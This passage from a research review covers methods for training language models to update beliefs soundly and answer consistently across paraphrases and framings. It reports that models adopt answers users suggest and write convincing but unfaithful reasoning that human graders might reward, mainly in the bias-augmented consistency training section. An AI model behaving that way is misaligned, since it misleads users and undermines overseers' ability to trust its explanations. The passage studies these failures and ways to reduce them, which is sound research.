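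Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and describe the effects as consistent, which seems to overstate the results. Rewarding probabilities made Llama's hail decisions worse in both formats, and rewarding a probability followed by a fitting decision did not clearly improve decisions on either hail or clinical notes.

### Rewarding an agent for waiting

An agent that can collect more evidence has to know when to stop. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, using small models that read images and text. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift cups before naming one. Before each action, it writes down the answers it considers possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". On turns when the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several possible answers, untrained models still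 gave a final answer between 3 and 68 percent of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Rewarding correct final answers makes this worse, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search. The simulator can provide a better reward because it can compute the exact posterior at each turn, using what each action would reveal for every possible hidden answer. A planning program looks ahead from this posterior *b* and assigns a probability π\*(*u* | *b*) to each action *u*. The main part of the agent's reward, the action term, is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the action it takes.

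Suppose the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, so cups 2 and 4 each have a probability of one half. The program values an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, here ln 0.5 = −0.69. Lifting cup 2 settles the matter either way. If the agent always answers correctly once it is certain, and time costs nothing, the value of lifting is ln 1 = 0. The program answers immediately with probability

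$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}}$$

where Δ is the value of answering minus the value of lifting, or −0.69, and τ sets how strictly the program prefers the better option. With τ = 0.1, this comes to 1/1025. Half of it goes to each cup, so answering "cup 4" has a probability of about 0.0005 and a reward of −7.6. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 has a probability of almost one half and a reward of −0.7.

During training, the agent tries several different turns from the same point in the game, and the algorithm compares each one with the average of the others. With two lifts and two answers, each lift scores 4.6 above that average and each answer 4.6 below. The calculation doesn't use the cylinder's true location, so a lucky guess gets the same penalty as an unlucky one.

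The reward can also include a belief term, which scores the written line against the answers that the evidence still allows. The table shows Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy in percent. The first column covers new rounds of the games used in training. The other two benchmarks were not used in training. Pro-Worlds has puzzles that the agent sees through a small moving window, and RoboQuest has robot tasks in simulated kitchens.

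| Reward | Training games | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Action term | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Action and belief terms | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Belief term only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| Action term, four times the data | 36.2 | 28.7 | 61.2 |

Adding the belief term made the belief line more accurate. On the training games, the line listed exactly the right possibilities on 57 percent of turns, compared with 39 percent under the action term alone. But the agent then committed almost every time the line named a single answer. When the line named one answer but the evidence still allowed several, the agent committed 95 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent under the action term alone. The belief-only run is a slightly unfair comparison because Sin and colleagues also switched off a filter that stops training from reinforcing actions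 the planning program rejects.

Training with the action term on the larger dataset improved all three models on all three benchmarks, by an average of 13 points over the same models with an untrained belief line. Very little of this came from better Bayesian updating. Sin and colleagues split the gain over untrained models without a belief line into the effect of answering with more evidence and the effect of answering more accurately on the same evidence. On the training games, the first effect added 26.7 points and the second subtracted 8.5. The trained agents' belief lines weren't consistently more accurate, and their steps were no more informative. The agents had learned to hold off answering when their own belief line listed several answers. After training, they answered despite such a line on at most 2.2 percent of the turns with insufficient evidence.

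Some of this may be caution, since guessing too early loses about seven points of reward and an unnecessary extra step loses almost none. About one in ten episodes ended without an answer.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Sin and colleagues tried both approaches on the same games. Fine-tuning on the planning program's actions raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, and the posterior reward raised it by 17.1. Part of the gap arose because the models trained by imitation wrote no belief line. Adding one to an untrained model raised accuracy by 3.8 points. Another likely cause is that imitation only gives a model practice in situations the planning program gets into, while reinforcement learning trains it largely on positions its own play produced, including bad ones. The word-game students lacked this kind of practice after losing the secret word.

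Imitation took less compute than the posterior reward, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Each student in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* took about one to eight GPU-hours to train on A100s. Training a smaller model with the posterior reward took 74 GPU-hours on the same hardware, or 30 with a less accurate variant.

Reinforcement learning has also transferred better to new tasks. When Li and colleagues trained a student on two of their puzzles and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model. On circuits, the share of puzzles in which its questions gathered enough evidence to identify the circuit fell from 46 percent before training to 5 percent after. Qiu and colleagues did find transfer from flights to hotels using imitation, but those two tasks have the same structure. The difference in transfer may have more to do with what the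 researchers taught than with their training method. Bookkeeping for a word game doesn't help a model work out a circuit, whereas the habit of looking further while several answers remain applies to almost any search.

### When nobody knows the correct probabilities

All of these methods take their probabilities from a simulator or a model that somebody wrote, and real evidence rarely comes with either. This limits the methods somewhat, but they need the simulator or model only during training. All three models that Sin and colleagues trained on other games scored 14 to 33 points higher on RoboQuest, which has no exact posterior, than the untrained models did without a belief line.

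The posterior may not need to be exact either. The exact circuit teacher produced a worse student than the approximate one (84.0 against 92.7 percent), although giving the film teacher a more accurate posterior raised its student's success from 34.5 to 40.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the circuit difference might not replicate. Wrong likelihoods, as with the flight teacher, are a more serious worry, and none of these studies measures how much damage they would do.

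In principle, actual outcomes can replace the simulator. If a release has a 0.46 probability of being late, a forecaster who says 0.46 has an expected squared error of 0.248, and one who says 0.30 has an expected squared error of 0.274. The difference, 0.0256, equals the penalty under the belief reward that uses the exact posterior. The same probability therefore earns the best score on average when forecasts are scored against outcomes, but each release is either late or not, so the training signal is much noisier and the developer needs many more examples.

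A better final score may also come from better priors, and few studies of training on real questions measure the revisions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks the stated probabilities of two trained agents while they research questions from three forecasting benchmarks. The last recorded probabilities were generally better than the first. In one case, the probability fell to 0.58 and eventually to 0.45 as the agent read the question's timing requirements more closely. The agents also became more confident on all three benchmarks, but this didn't always make them more accurate. Any forecaster that finds relevant news should improve as it reads, so the improvement is weak evidence that training taught the agents to revise. The Martingale Score, or the same measurements on the agents before training, would be more informative.

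Igoe and colleagues did compare belief revision before and after training, using scientific evidence. They paired a result that supports a hypothesis with a copy in which the effect goes the other way. If the two are independent, the change in odds from seeing both should equal the product of the changes from seeing each alone. Qwen3, without reasoning, missed this by 7.54 decibels, or a factor of about 5.7 in the odds. All three trained versions came closer. The version with the best Brier score, a classifier, was the least consistent of the three and the most affected by the order of the results.

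## Training for the same answer across paraphrases and framings

A developer can train a model for prompt invariance without correct posteriors or real outcomes. If the model gives a release a 0.30 chance of being delayed under one wording and 0.50 under another, the developer can penalise the difference.

### The divergence penalty

Many methods add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

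$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(p_1, p_2)$$

The task loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. p₁ and p₂ are the model's output distributions under two wordings of the same question, D measures how much they differ, and λ sets how much weight this difference gets.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a token probability of 0.8 under the first wording and 0.6 under the second. The KL divergence is 0.092 in one direction and 0.105 in the other, and symmetric KL is their average, 0.098. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, here 0.7, and comes to 0.024. Symmetric KL has no upper limit, but JS can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so a single pair with very different answers can't dominate training.

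A third approach asks the question in many wordings and trains the model to give the majority answer to all of them, treating that answer as the correct label (a "pseudo-label"). The table compares the three approaches for pairs of wordings that both favour "yes". The last column is the average of −ln p("yes").

| Probability of "yes" under the two wordings | Symmetric KL | JS divergence | Pseudo-label loss |
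|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.098 | 0.024 | 0.367 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.357 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.817 | 0.143 | 0.260 |

The pseudo-label loss is lowest for the pair that disagrees most, because it measures how far the answers are from certainty. It reaches zero only when both probabilities are 1. Pushing answers towards certainty may be harmless for a question with a definite answer, but it is wrong for a forecast. In the earlier release example, the correct probability of a slip after one bug report is 0.46. If a model gives this probability under every wording, every vote is for an on-time release, and training on that pseudo-label would push the probability towards 0.

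### Collapse to one answer

A model that answers "yes" to everything with the same probability has a divergence penalty of zero. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google that reads images and text, to answer yes/no questions about chest X-rays consistently. They first trained on symmetric KL alone, and within one pass through the training data the model was answering "Yes" to every question whatever the X-ray showed, and its accuracy had fallen to chance.

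They prevented this by adding the negative log probability of the correct answer under each wording to the loss, with the same weight as the consistency term. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model gives it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 under the two wordings, the accuracy loss is 0.73 and the consistency loss is 0.10, for a total of 0.83. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 has no consistency loss, but its accuracy loss is 0.02 when the answer is "yes" and 9.2 when it is "no". If the two answers are equally common, its accuracy loss averages 4.6, so training no longer favors giving the same answer to every question.

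Sadanandan and Behzadan used the combined loss to train low-rank adapters on 500 pairs of paraphrased questions. Rewording changed the answer to 23 of 158 test questions before training and 7 after it. The average gap in log odds between wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33, so rewording typically changed the odds by a factor of about 5 before training and 1.4 after it. Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

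The improvement partly carried over to PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays that the training didn't use. The share of changed answers fell from 13.6 to 7.8 percent and the log-odds gap from 1.08 to 0.35, while accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.4 percent. These were still yes/no questions about chest X-rays, so they tested the model on new images and patients more than on a new task. The study is unusual in measuring the gap in probabilities as well as answers. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the probabilities are better, because halving all of a model's log odds would halve the gap without changing any answers.

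Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked for the source of the inconsistency inside the model, and their finding shows a danger in penalising every difference. A feature they extracted from the activations at layer 17 was strongly active for questions such as "Is there radiographic evidence of pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) and inactive for questions such as "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" They treat this sensitivity as a candidate cause of the changed answers. But a radiologist who sees a pneumothorax should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the model needs to tell them apart.

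The evidence that this feature causes the inconsistency is also weak. In the one case tested by intervention, the model gave "yes" log odds of 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?" Removing the feature's contribution recovered 28 percent of the shift, compared with 8 percent for randomly chosen features. Both questions ask whether something is present, so a feature that separates presence from exclusion shouldn't have distinguished them. The experiments don't test whether the trained model still gives opposite answers to presence and exclusion questions.

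### Majority votes without labels

The accuracy term requires known correct answers, which removes much of the appeal of training on consistency. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses majority votes instead. The model chooses an answer to each question under 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half of the wordings produce the same answer, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, training skips the question. The method then selects the wordings on which the model gives the majority answer most confidently. A JS term brings the model's answer distributions for these wordings closer together, and a KL term pulls the distributions for the remaining wordings towards the average of the confident ones.

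The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on each of 11 English classification datasets. They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen wordings get the same answer, and performance with F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. The table shows the average change in percentage points from the untrained model. Swarm distillation is an earlier method that trains a model to make its answers to pairs of wordings match, without a vote.

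| Training | Agreement | Average F1 | Spread of F1 across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Majority vote only | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Majority vote and divergence terms | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the vote. The divergence terms add about half a point to F1 and nothing to agreement. The full method also worked on Llama 3.2 3B, raising agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

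Performance can improve without labels because the majority answer is often more accurate than the answer to a single wording. This fails when the model is bad at the task. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's agreement rose from 85.0 to 87.0 percent while its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. On a test of what a pronoun refers to, agreement rose by about one point and F1 fell slightly.

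A model that always gave the same answer would also satisfy the majority-vote loss, because every vote would be unanimous. Hejabi and colleagues therefore checked whether the trained model still distinguished between classes. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the distance between the two classes in the final layer's activations rose from 0.028 to 0.032, and the average distance from an example to the centre of its own class fell from 0.022 to 0.018. This is good evidence that training did not make the model give a constant answer on that dataset.

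The experiments tested new wordings and new tasks separately. On four datasets, the model was trained with some of the wordings and tested on five others. Agreement and F1 improved on the unseen wordings, and training on more wordings generally helped. For new tasks, the model was trained separately on each of eight datasets and tested each time on the other ten. F1 rose in 74 of the 80 combinations and agreement in 64, with average gains of about 7.6 and 7.5 points. However, the three datasets on which the model was weakest were excluded from training, so the transfer results don't show what happens when a model learns from bad votes.

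F1 rose almost as much on other tasks as on the training task, which is suspicious. A model can't learn much about pronouns from practising story endings, so much of the gain may come from learning how to answer prompts in this format. Hejabi and colleagues didn't evaluate calibration, and pseudo-labels are a reason to expect overconfidence.

### Checking a paraphrase before answering

A model can also learn to compare different wordings of a question in its written reasoning, without a training penalty on its probabilities. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, fine-tuned three small models to restate each question, write a paraphrase and check that the paraphrase leads to the same option.

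To build the test set, also called RoParQ, Choi took multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and had two commercial models write one paraphrase each, giving three wordings of every question. Llama 3.1 8B then answered each wording with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama got all eight right for one or two of the three wordings. For each question, Choi computed the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings. The consistency score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average of these deviations, so each extra point means that the average deviation has halved.

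| Model | Subject | Accuracy (%) | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1 → 79.8 | 2.186 → 2.629 |
| | Mathematics | 73.8 → 68.5 | 1.924 → 2.316 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7 → 73.5 | 2.663 → 2.854 |
| | Mathematics | 34.4 → 40.5 | 2.728 → 2.617 |
| Qwen3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2 → 82.1 | 2.848 → 2.920 |
| | Mathematics | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.489 → 4.856 |

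Llama's average standard deviation on general knowledge fell from 0.22 to 0.16. Some of this improvement is probably a selection effect. The test contains only questions on which Llama was inconsistent, partly by chance, so almost any change to its weights would tend to make it look more consistent. The other two models, which were not used to choose the questions, improved less than half as much on general knowledge.

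The mathematics results show why consistency scores should be reported with accuracy. Before training, Mistral answered 34 percent of the questions correctly but scored higher for consistency than Llama, which answered 74 percent correctly. After training, Llama became more consistent but lost five points of accuracy, while Mistral became less consistent and more accurate.

The test questions were new, but they came from the same four benchmarks and two paraphrasing models as the training questions. The results therefore don't show whether the habit of checking a paraphrase carries over to other kinds of rewording or other tasks. The score also uses only the chosen options, so a model could look perfectly consistent even if its probability for the right option moved between 0.51 and 0.99 across paraphrases.

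### Does the penalty work on new wordings?

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, provides the most direct test of the divergence penalty by comparing it with ordinary training on the same set of wordings. The experiments used four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The training data covered 48 datasets, most with several human-written prompt templates. The main test used new templates on 11 unseen datasets, the same 11 that Hejabi and colleagues used.

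Dataset averages hide much of a model's sensitivity to the prompt template. If the model does better on half the questions with one template and on the other half with another, the two templates can have the same average score even though the choice of template affects every answer. Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst template for each question and found that comparing dataset averages hid 54 percent of it on average. The thesis therefore measures how much each question's score varies across templates, excluding questions the model fails under every template.

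The JS penalty was unreliable by this measure. It gave the best results of any method on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it gave the largest variation and did worse than training on just the first template of each dataset. Sadrieh chose the penalty's weight using only the smallest Llama model, so a better weight might have helped Qwen.

On the Llama models, the penalty worked as intended on the training templates, producing the lowest divergence of any method, but this advantage disappeared on the unseen tasks and templates. Across methods, lower JS divergence correlated with less variation in scores on familiar tasks and templates (about 0.7), but the correlation was close to zero on unseen ones. The success on Llama 3.1 8B therefore probably had a cause other than closer agreement between output distributions. The main test changed the tasks and templates together, so it can't separate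 their effects.

These results seem to contradict the broad transfer that Hejabi and colleagues report, but the two studies use different baselines. Hejabi and colleagues compare their method with an untrained model, so their gains include anything the model learns from training on such prompts. Sadrieh compares against models trained on the same templates without the penalty. Simply shuffling all the templates together gave the highest average performance in three of the four models, though it didn't reliably reduce variation. Both studies suggest that the divergence term contributes less than exposure to many wordings.

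Sadrieh's own method changes how training combines the wordings. Each wording produces a proposed change to every weight, and for 57 percent of the weights in one Llama model, at least two wordings produced changes with opposite signs. If three wordings produce changes of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, ordinary training averages them to +0.13. Sadrieh's method first discards the smallest changes, then picks the sign with the larger total, here positive, and averages only the changes with that sign to get +0.4. This roughly halved the variation on the two small models. The advantage disappeared on the 8-billion-weight models, which Sadrieh trained with low-rank adapters.

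Greater stability didn't always mean better answers here either. Sadrieh examined six especially unstable questions. After the new training, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

Human-written templates may also be an easy test. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reword factual questions so that another model would answer them wrongly, while keeping their meaning. On a set of simple factual questions that GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, a single rewording caused an error 9.9 percent of the time, and at least one of five rewordings did so 26 percent of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 37 and 74 percent.

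These rates probably overestimate the effect of wording. The test keeps only questions that a model got right the first time, including lucky guesses, and Qwen2.5-7B got only 23 percent of the questions right. In both training and testing, the same language model judged whether the rewording preserved the meaning, so the rewriter may have learned to make changes in meaning that this model misses. Still, a developer who wants to claim prompt invariance should test on rewordings chosen for their difficulty. Yu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on their paraphrases makes models more accurate under rewording.

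### When a framing carries information

A framing changes what a description emphasises without changing the stated facts. A manager might tell a model that 70 percent of a team's releases ship on time or that 30 percent ship late. If the model's estimate for the next release depends on which wording it is given, this is sometimes the same fault as sensitivity to paraphrase, and the penalty can then treat it the same way.

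Other framings reverse the question. "How likely is the release to slip?" and "How likely is it to ship on time?" should get answers that add up to 1, so the penalty has to compare the first answer with 1 minus the second. Training the two answers to match would push both towards 0.50. The questions about finding and ruling out a pneumothorax have the same structure.

The hardest framings to handle are those a speaker chooses for a reason. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) argued that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because the choice between them can reveal something the speaker knows. A listener who reacts differently to the two may therefore be reasoning well.

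Suppose that managers whose teams are getting slower use the "30 percent slip" description 60 percent of the time, and managers whose teams are improving use it 30 percent of the time. Hearing it doubles the odds that the team is getting slower, just as the earlier bug report doubled the odds of a delay. If the prior probability that the team is getting slower is 0.50, it rises to 0.67 after this description and falls to 0.36 after the other one. A divergence penalty would push these two answers together even though both are correct.

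The paraphrase studies can't teach a model this distinction. In their data, a template or a rewriting program supplies the wording regardless of the answer, so the wording carries no evidence and ignoring it is correct. After training, the model gets prompts from people who choose their own words, and those choices can be evidence. A better training set would vary how the framing was chosen. The model's answers should match across two descriptions if a coin toss decided which one it was shown, but they may differ if a manager who has read all the bug reports decided.

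The best-known framing effect concerns gains and losses. People often prefer a guaranteed result when a problem describes outcomes as lives saved, but a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths. There seems to be little research on training language models against this effect, and none of the paraphrase studies above tests it. Paraphrase training may not fix it, since the divergence penalty transferred poorly in Sadrieh's experiments. A useful study would check that a model makes the same choice under both descriptions but changes its choice when the number of lives at stake changes.

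### The case for optimising self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency as a general goal. Standard training scores each response separately, but some faults appear only when someone compares responses. For example, a reply that agrees with a user's opinion can look reasonable until the same model gives the opposite reply to a user with the opposite opinion. Pres, Li and colleagues treat this shift as another failure of invariance, although a user's opinion is sometimes evidence.

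Their framework pairs a relation between inputs with the relation that the outputs should then have. Paraphrases should get the same output, which they call an invariance. Two statements that contradict each other should get opposite verdicts, which they call an equivariance because the output changes in step with the input. Bayes' rule would fit the same scheme. If the second prompt adds a bug report with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds in the second answer should be double those in the first. An objective of this kind could penalise a model for failing to change its answer when it should, as well as for changing it when it shouldn't.

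Pres and colleagues argue that such rules are practical because checking whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing a correct answer. Existing language models could both generate the related questions and judge the responses. They discuss the objection that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the rules, and reply that the rules are easier to specify than the behaviour itself. This reply is plausible for simple paraphrases, but less so for framings, where the correct rule depends on why the speaker chose the words. A language model acting as judge might also overlook the same differences in meaning as the model being trained.

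The other main objection is that a model can be consistently wrong. Pres and colleagues accept that training on consistency alone could produce empty or overcautious answers that never contradict each other. They recommend combining it with ordinary training for helpful answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. The first remedy resembles the accuracy term in the X-ray study. The second would not correct the model's existing errors, which consistency training can reinforce. Pres and colleagues don't argue for perfect consistency, and they leave open how much consistency training would harm tasks on which a model should respond flexibly to context.

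If a model gives different answers to the same question, replacing them with their average always lowers the average squared error. For example, replacing answers of 0.30 and 0.50 with 0.40 lowers it by 0.01 whether or not the release slips. This is the counterpart of the trader's sure profit in the Dutch book argument. The guarantee depends on moving both answers to their average. If training makes the model answer 0.30 both times, the average squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.09 when the release ships on time but rises from 0.37 to 0.49 when it slips. A divergence penalty is zero whether both answers are 0.30 or both are 0.40.

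## Bias-augmented consistency training

A divergence penalty doesn't specify which of two answers should change. If the prompts differ only because a user has added a guess to one, the developer has a reason to prefer the model's answer to the clean prompt, the one without the guess, because the guess can't have influenced that answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) therefore uses that answer as the training target for the prompt with the guess. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced the method and tested it on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model from 2023.

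They wanted to correct the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Co-author Miles Turpin had earlier found with others that when every example in a prompt had the answer "(A)", models argued for "(A)" on a new question too, without mentioning the pattern. *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain of Thought Prompting*, a post about that research, suggested making a model's reasoning depend less on its context, for example by training it to give consistent explanations.

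### One question through the procedure

In one training question, Jane thinks today is 11 March 2002, but it is actually 12 March. The model must pick the date one week ago from six options. Given the clean prompt and told to think step by step, GPT-3.5 works out the actual date, subtracts seven days and answers D, 5 March 2002. A program then picks one of the six options at random, in this case E, and adds a cue to the prompt: "If you ask me, my answer would be E." The developer fine-tunes the model on the cued prompt, with the original reasoning and the answer D as the target.

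The training doesn't require anyone to know that D is correct. If GPT-3.5 had answered C, the target would have been C. Many of the targets were wrong, since GPT-3.5 correctly answered only 59 percent of the questions from BIG-Bench Hard, one of the training datasets, when it reasoned step by step. Training on wrong targets can still remove the cue's influence, because that influence is the difference between the model's answers with and without the cue, whether or not either answer is right.

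In principle, the targets also preserve the model's uncertainty. Chua and colleagues sampled them with some randomness, so if GPT-3.5 picks D on 70 percent of runs for a certain kind of question, about 70 percent of the targets will be D. A model that fitted them perfectly would also give D a probability of 0.70 when the cue is present. Majority voting would instead push that probability towards 1. But the experiments measured only which option the model chose, so they don't show whether its probabilities stayed the same.

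Choosing the option at random is important because it gives the cue a likelihood ratio of 1. The program names E one time in six whether or not E is correct, so the model should ignore the cue. If the program named only wrong options, a cue for E would prove that E was wrong, and a model that had given D a probability of 0.5 and E a probability of 0.3 should raise D to 0.71. Training on such cues would teach the model to avoid whatever a user suggests, including correct answers. It would also require labels to identify the wrong options.

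Some of the random cues were therefore right. In one logic puzzle with a yes/no answer, the user was confident that the answer wasn't "Yes", and the correct answer was "No". Real users probably guess right more often than chance, which would make their guesses weak evidence, but this training teaches the model to ignore them.

To keep the model from just learning to ignore one sentence, the researchers used 64 GPT-4-written paraphrases of the cue, added negative versions and varied where the cue appeared. They trained on 10,000 cued prompts, half with reasoning in the target and half with only an answer. The questions came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from two collections of science questions, OpenBookQA and ARC. Another 10,000 examples paired ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own replies to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

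Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs can change its behaviour even if no prompt contains a cue. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a control on clean prompts and the model's answers to them, with the same data mixture and number of tokens as in bias-augmented training. They trained each version eight times and averaged the results.

### The biased reasoning rate

In the tests, the cue always points to a wrong option. The biased reasoning rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses that option when the prompt contains the cue, minus the share on which the original model chooses it without the cue. Before BCT, GPT-3.5 chose the option the user suggested 35.5 percent of the time, and it chose the same option 12.5 percent of the time without the suggestion, so the rate was 23.0 percentage points. After BCT, it chose the suggested option 15.6 percent of the time, which lowered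 the rate by 86 percent, to 3.1 points. Most of the wrong answers that still matched the suggestion were probably mistakes the model would have made without it.

The model's accuracy on these cued questions rose from 48 to 59 percent, close to the 62 percent that untrained GPT-3.5 scored without a cue. The researchers took 150 questions from each of four datasets not used in training: LogiQA (logic), MMLU (academic and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). They picked these datasets because cues strongly affected GPT-3.5 on them, so the untrained model's rates may overstate the problem on ordinary questions.

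BCT would have limited use if developers had to anticipate every possible cue. Chua and colleagues trained the model only on prompts with suggested answers, then tested eight other ways of biasing it. The table gives the biased reasoning rate in percentage points.

| What biases the model | Untrained | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
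| The user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The prompt includes a trivial fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Earlier examples suggest judging bets by their outcomes | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| A wrong answer appears as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
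| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two responses to compare appear in a different order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| *Average of the eight not used in training* | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average fell by 37 percent, but part of this drop also occurred in the control. The average was 27 with BCT and 38 with the control, a reduction of about 29 percent. For the black squares, more than half of the improvement also appeared in the control, which was trained without cues.

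The rows for "Are you sure?" and answer order use a different measure, which is how often the model changes its answer. This assumes that an unbiased model never would. That assumption is questionable for "Are you sure?", because the model gives its first answer without reasoning and its last one with reasoning. Reasoning could change some answers even without a challenge, so both the 50 and the 17 are probably too high.

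### Why the training helped with some cues more than others

Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in how well the training transferred, and similarity to the training cue, a user's suggestion, predicts transfer poorly. A wrong answer in an earlier example and a wrong answer in the model's own earlier reply both resemble that cue because they present a particular option as correct, but BCT reduced the effect of the first by 71 percent and the second by only 26 percent. "Are you sure?" is less similar because it encourages the model to switch without mentioning a particular option, yet BCT reduced its effect by 66 percent.

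They offer explanations for the two weakest results. Most cues probably work by anchoring the model to a particular answer, but an argument also contains reasoning steps, which GPT-3.5 tended to copy into its own reasoning. Learning to ignore an option someone has named wouldn't prevent this copying. Answer order adds no text to the prompt, so the model has nothing to learn to ignore.

The weak transfer to arguments may also be partly desirable. An argument gives reasons, so it isn't strictly a cue, and a model that learned to ignore arguments would have a worse fault than the one BCT corrects. In this test all the arguments were for wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 got only 14 percent of the questions right after reading them. It needed to judge the arguments better, and training it to disregard unsupported suggestions doesn't teach that.

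Some of the other prompts contain evidence too. In the black-square prompt shown in the paper, the square appears beside the correct answer in four examples before it appears beside a wrong one. If each example had four options, a randomly placed square would match the correct answer all four times with probability 1/256. Someone unsure of the final answer would have good reason to follow the square.

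The betting prompts are similar. In one, a man has a 97 percent chance of winning $50 and a 3 percent chance of losing $5, and he loses. The intended answer is that he was right to play, because the expected value was positive. But in all the earlier examples the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so those examples fit judging by the outcome as well as they fit judging by expected value. Chua and colleagues accept that judging by the outcome is a plausible reading at first sight, although they score it as biased.

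Variety in the training cues mattered more than the number of cued examples. With a single phrasing of the suggestion, the reduction on the eight other biases was 20 percent instead of 37. The control achieved 12 percent, so training on one phrasing lost about two thirds of BCT's advantage over the control. With only 2,000 cued examples in a training set of 100,000, the reduction was still 34 percent.

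Another version trained the model to give bare answers to cued prompts. When the model then had to reason step by step in tests, its average rate on the eight other biases was 29.9 points, compared with 26.6 after training with reasoning. Chua and colleagues infer that cues affect bare answers and written reasoning through similar mechanisms. On the bets, however, the rate after training on bare answers was 38 points, slightly worse than with no training. That task requires calculating an expected value, which the model doesn't practice when it trains on bare answers.

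### Convincing reasoning for a wrong answer

A cue can change the model's argument as well as its answer. In one MMLU question about what is most likely to produce stronger economic growth, the correct answer is investment tax credits. After a prompt that pointed to "a falling stock of capital goods", GPT-3.5 wrote that such a fall can mean businesses are investing in newer, more efficient technology. Chua and colleagues call this coherent biased reasoning, because the argument is consistent and supports the final answer even though its premises may be false. Incoherent biased reasoning contradicts the answer or contains another obvious logical error.

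Coherent cases are a problem for training methods that rely on people to check a model's reasoning. A grader who doesn't know much economics might accept the argument about capital goods and reward the model for it. BCT trains the model to reason as it did without the cue, so no one has to evaluate the argument.

The researchers collected 971 responses to biased prompts on MMLU questions. Without knowing which model had written each response, they rated the coherence of the 439 that chose the wrong option the prompt pointed to. Coherent biased reasoning made up 27.2 percent of all responses from untrained GPT-3.5, 21.9 percent from the control and 15.1 percent after BCT. Incoherent biased reasoning fell much less, from 24.1 to 20.8 percent. BCT therefore had its greatest effect on the errors a human checker would be most likely to miss. These percentages include questions on which the model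 would have chosen the wrong option even without a biased prompt, so some of the remaining 15.1 percent is ordinary error.

### Consistency and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so Chua and colleagues test whether the explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. On a question about oil spills, GPT-3.5 first wrote that oil reduces the nutrients available to plants, and answered A. A reader would expect it to answer A again, but when a cue in the prompt pointed to B, the model wrote that oil can break down and increase the nutrients, and answered B. If BCT had removed the cue's effect, the reader's prediction would have been correct.

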